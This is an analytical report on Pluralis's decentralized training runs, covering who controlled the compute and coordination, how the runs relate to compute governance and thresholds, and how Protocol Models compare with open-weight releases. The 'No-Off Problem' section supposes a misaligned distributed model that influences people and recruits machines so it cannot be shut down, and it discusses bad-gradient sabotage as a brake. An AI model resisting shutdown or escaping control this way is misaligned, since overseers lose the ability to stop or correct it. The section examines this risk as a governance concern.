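Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, all the GPUs together had a rated capacity of 39,749 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). Pluralis's nodes in the first stage supplied 4,030 of these and its nodes in the last stage 8,061, together 30% of the total. Each of these 24 nodes had about 504 teraFLOPS. If the company's 20 middle-stage nodes used the same GPUs, they added about 10,080 teraFLOPS, bringing its share to 56%.

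Around the public opening, the dashboard showed 61 nodes with a combined 28,420 teraFLOPS, an average of about 466 each, and Pluralis supplied 92% of the total. Its middle-stage nodes were probably about as powerful as the others, so Pluralis appears to have supplied more than half of the computing power even after the contributor places had filled.

Besides controlling hardware, Pluralis chose which text went through the model and in what order, since the dashboard listed all the trainers as its own. Only Pluralis nodes calculated the averages, while contributor nodes sent in their weights and received the results. Avraham and colleagues give a practical reason: if a machine leaves while averaging its share of the weights, every copy of the stage misses that part of the update. Pluralis nodes also saved the copies that newcomers started from.

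A single Pluralis service, the Authorizer, controlled who could take part. It checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a digital credential that other workers could verify for themselves. Credentials expired quickly, so the company could remove participants by not renewing theirs. Pluralis had no direct access to contributors' machines and could monitor them only through the information they sent out.

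According to Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance*, losing workers stops training only if a stage has none left. By that standard, Pluralis-8B could have continued more slowly without any contributors, but it would have stopped without Pluralis because it would have lost its first and last stages.

### What the September run changed

Pluralis-13B, which the company describes as a systems test, removed trainers. Workers at the first stage read the text themselves, and each worker sends its activations directly to a worker it chooses at the next stage. As a result, Pluralis no longer controls the routing, and activations don't have to return to a trainer after every stage.

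Coordination became more centralized. In Pluralis-8B, workers found one another through directories spread across the participating machines. Once contributors joined, lookups and updates took nine to ten times as long as before, which Avraham and colleagues accepted in July as a drawback of decentralization. By September, Pluralis had replaced the directories with a central service called the Metadata Store. Workers use it to register, report their progress, and find partners for averaging and the next worker for each passage. The store holds no weights and handles no training text, but Pluralis hosts it on its own infrastructure. The company does not appear to have published who ran which stages in September, so it is unclear whether contributors held the first or last stage this time.

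## What it would mean for regulation, shutdown and open-weight AI

Governments that want to control advanced AI mostly do it through the data centers that train models and the companies behind them. A model trained on thousands of scattered machines might have no data center or company behind it. How much that matters depends first on the model's size. One as small as Pluralis-8B hardly needs special rules, but Long argues that a paid network could outgrow any company.

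### Could a network reach frontier scale?

Long's argument rests on Bitcoin's average power draw in 2022, 17 gigawatts, which is about 71 times the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's 350,000 H100 chips would draw. Single data centers have since passed 0.24 gigawatts. Colossus 2, the largest in September 2026, can supply about 946 megawatts to its computing hardware. By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Bitcoin's 2022 average is 18 times Colossus 2's capacity and about 16.5 times New Carlisle's. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for one site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Bitcoin's lead is shrinking quickly.

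Measured in dollars, Bitcoin has no lead over a gigawatt-scale AI site. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) values Bitcoin's mining machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly the price of one such site. The estimate uses a mining company's costs of about $30 million per 15 megawatts, or $2 million per megawatt. An AI site at $30 billion per gigawatt costs $30 million per megawatt, 15 times as much, so Bitcoin looks much bigger when compared in watts than in dollars.

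Dollars are the better guide here because Bitcoin's machines cannot train a language model. People would have to buy AI chips to build a network of that size, so its growth would depend on how much they would spend in return for a share. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that company's spending alone at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Contributors could instead lend chips they already own. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million or so H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But Google and Meta have a large part of the rest, and it is unclear how much is idle.

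In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that known methods of reducing network traffic would probably allow decentralized training at frontier scale, with some loss of quality, so it does not treat slow connections as the main barrier. Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. But the largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier, and at those rates they would need another five and a half years to catch up.

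A lack of hardware could also stop the growth. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, well short of a frontier run. AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's mining hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier run at the time. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for a frontier run this decade.

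A strong model may not need that much, however. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

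Pluralis-8B used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about 3,200 times less than that level. At the speed of that run, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 years. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. If they kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass 10²⁶ before the end of 2027. Pluralis-8B is not evidence that this growth is continuing, since it used less computation than the largest runs of 2025. Equal computation would also not produce an equal model. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

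### Rules that rely on data centers and companies

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips, data centers and amounts of computation used to train it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says it appeals to policymakers because they can detect large computing sites, restrict access to advanced chips and measure how much computation a model took. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a training method for smaller machines, presents decentralized training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance relies on. That is true only if such machines can train capable models, which is still in doubt.

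Whether anyone is in charge also matters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training "distributed" when one coordinator runs it across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. They call it "decentralized" when a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates centrally. Distributed training leaves regulators with a company to hold responsible. Pluralis-8B was trained on a community's machines but under a company's control, so it meets only half of the definition of "decentralized".

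Training thresholds would no longer have a single developer to apply to. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Ansari notes that regulators depend on developers to report their own totals. A public run could make the total easier to check, because a network that pays for computation has to count it. But when a model has thousands of owners in many countries, it is far from obvious who would have to carry out the duties. It could be whoever designed the model, the contributors who own it or the people selling access.

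Lowering a compute threshold would cover smaller training runs, but it would not settle that question. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, after earlier supporting 10²⁶ as a starting point in California. The training compute for Pluralis-8B is about 1/325 of even the lower figure.

Some rules define the hardware they cover in terms of data centers. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that combined more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links of 100 gigabits per second. The GPUs in Pluralis-8B had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and contributors could join at 200 megabits per second. The run was too small to be covered, but even a very large run over home connections would not have met the order's definition.

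Distributed training is also harder to detect. Cloud companies keep records of the chips, power and network traffic their customers use, and software can identify AI training from these records with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to disguise it. Ansari reports that accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. Machines in people's homes have no cloud provider to keep records. Large sites already account for only a minority of the world's AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 60 giant sites, built or under construction, with capacity equal to about 27% of the deployed total.

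Chip export rules should hold up better. Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain useful because training over slow connections changes how people can combine chips, but not how many they need. Companies with dense clusters can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover. Long hopes that smaller countries could contribute computing power to a shared model and own part of it. If that worked, a country's access to AI would depend less on having a large cluster of its own, and export rules would have less control over who benefits.

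Company audits depend most on a named developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal systems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift some of that computing power away from making models more capable. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each lab commit not to pass certain levels of training loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A public network could publish its loss more readily than a company would, but it would have trouble making the commitment because no one could promise on behalf of people who have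 yet to join.

Several measures would still work:

- Cloud and rental companies can check their customers' identities. Pluralis's runs already include rented machines, so these checks would cover part of the network.
- Regulators can place duties on whoever coordinates a run, as long as someone does.
- Export rules could also cover memory speed and the links between chips in the same machine, as Kryś and colleagues suggest.
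- Chips could eventually count their own operations, wherever they are. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such meters, then four more years before enough chips have them.

Kryś and colleagues add that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime. Present evidence suggests that Pluralis's models are well behind the frontier.

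### The No-Off Problem

A company can stop its model by switching off the servers. Long considers the loss of that option the core risk of Protocol Learning and calls it the No-Off Problem. A model split across machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online to hold it. If the model could influence people, whether because alignment had failed or because its trainers intended it, it could also recruit more machines. Long stresses that this would not require self-awareness.

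Earnings make the problem worse, because each contributor gives up more by leaving as the model becomes more valuable. Newcomers would also have to turn down that money, or they would replace the people who left.

The model stops once any stage has no copies left. Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, which is stricter than necessary. In a network with 32 stages and ten copies of each, if half the machines leave at random, there is a 97% chance that every stage still has a copy. If 90% leave, the chance is about one in 900,000. The remaining machines could restore a missing stage from a saved copy, though, so a lasting shutdown also depends on who keeps the saved weights.

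The method of checking contributors' work affects what outsiders could do. Under the deposit scheme, contributors lose their deposit if a spot check catches them faking work. Suppose a piece of work costs $1 to do honestly, pays $1.20 and has a 2% chance of being checked. Faking it pays less on average than doing it honestly if the deposit is above about $49, and faking loses money on average if the deposit is above about $59. At that rate of checking, 49 false results still get through on average for each one caught.

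This deters people who want to make money, but someone who wants to stop the run can treat the lost deposits as a cost. Long sees this as a possible emergency brake, because outsiders who judged a large run to be dangerous could spend heavily to derail it with bad gradients. If every piece of work came with a nearly perfect proof that takes little compute, the network could reject those gradients. Long suggests that the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting the communication links.

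Sabotaging training with bad gradients would be a poor way to stop a model. It could ruin a training run, but it wouldn't affect a finished model, which no longer needs gradients. Rivals and vandals could use it as easily as a worried government. Long also requires that training survive sabotage by some of the nodes, so progress toward that goal would make this method less effective.

None of this applies yet to Pluralis's own training. The company decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B and ran stages the model could not work without, so it could have ended the run at any time. A regulator would have known which company to contact. The No-Off Problem would arise if Pluralis succeeded in making its own role in training unnecessary.

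### Can transparency replace someone in charge?

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. Companies keep their data and methods secret, so users cannot tell whether a model has dangerous behavior that was planted or overlooked. In a public training run, the data, the design and every later change would be known. The model's owners would have to agree on changes, so no single owner could turn it to harmful ends. Long also expects companies to race less, because pooling computing power would produce better models than competing.

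Kryś and colleagues see some of the same benefits, including a check on concentrated power. They add that people might let a model learn from their private data if the data stayed on their own machines.

Public methods help because outsiders know which collection of text Pluralis-8B learned from and can read the code that trained it. But Long goes too far in claiming that this openness removes the entire risk of hidden behavior. Nobody can reliably predict what a large model will do by reading its training data, and a hostile contributor's false gradients would not appear in the published design.

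A jointly owned model could also be harder to withdraw once a problem is found. If researchers discovered that a company's model gave effective help with cyberattacks, its managers could withdraw it the same day. In a network, the owners would have to agree to withdraw the model, and those with the most influence would probably be those who earn the most from it. Long's account of the No-Off Problem explains why they might refuse.

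The owners could agree on a shutdown rule before training begins. If a small group could trigger a shutdown, that group would have the kind of control the network is meant to avoid. Requiring a large majority might make a shutdown too slow in an emergency. The claim that shared governance is safer depends on how such decisions would work, which Long does not explain.

The argument about racing has a different weakness, which is that companies would have a reason to stop competing only once a network could train better models than they can. Until then the network is one more competitor, and by Epoch AI's estimate it will probably remain one for the rest of the decade.

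Transparency is therefore useful alongside a responsible party, but it is a poor substitute for one. Pluralis-8B had both, since its data and code were public and a company could stop the run.

### Compared with an open-weight model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a Protocol Model is meant to stay inside its network. This changes how people can use it and how others can intervene.

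| | Open-weight model | Protocol Model, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Anyone can study the weights, but the developer may keep the data and methods secret | The data and methods are public, but nobody can study the full weights |
| Fine-tuning (further training to change behavior) | Anyone can do it without permission | Only within the network and under its rules |
| Private use | Possible on the user's own hardware | Requests need credentials and pass through other people's machines |
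| Misuse | Users can remove the safeguards | The owners can block harmful changes, if they choose to |
| Recall after release | Impossible once others have copies | Possible if enough owners cooperate |

The case for Protocol Models is strongest on misuse and recall. Long points out that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and share the altered version. Many participants would have to cooperate to change a Protocol Model in this way. This advantage lasts only as long as the protection against copying does, because one complete stolen copy would be as hard to recall as any open-weight model.

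The comparison is less favorable on shutdown. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing weights does not give everyone a model's full capability, because running a large model for many users still takes specialized computing power that few can afford and that is usually in data centers. Governments can intervene at those data centers, but a network that also serves its model from scattered machines might have no comparable place to intervene. Open-weight models can run that way too. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system that has served a model with 70 billion weights at up to six tokens per second, though its volunteers have no earnings to protect from a shutdown.

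Petals also suggests a way to relax the limits on fine-tuning. Its users can train and share small add-ons that change a model's behavior without changing the underlying weights. A Protocol Model might allow similar add-ons, but the network would have to decide which ones to accept.

Supporters can fairly say Protocol Learning is more open than a company's release of finished weights. Outsiders can see how the model is made, help make it and, if Long's plan works, own part of it. Avraham and colleagues describe this as a path to "open-source frontier training with economic sustainability".

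The objection is that open source normally lets people run, study and change what they receive without asking anyone. A user of a Protocol Model gets access much like a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic does, and depends on the network to keep providing it. A hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own machines could use an open-weight model but not a Protocol Model.

The objection is right about the model, even if the training is open. Joint training does not require keeping the weights secret. Long describes Hivemind, an earlier volunteer project in which anyone may take the trained weights once training ends. Pluralis withholds its weights because its plan for paying contributors requires it. Epoch AI expects decentralized training to produce larger open models if such networks keep releasing their weights, but a network that followed Long's plan would not release them.
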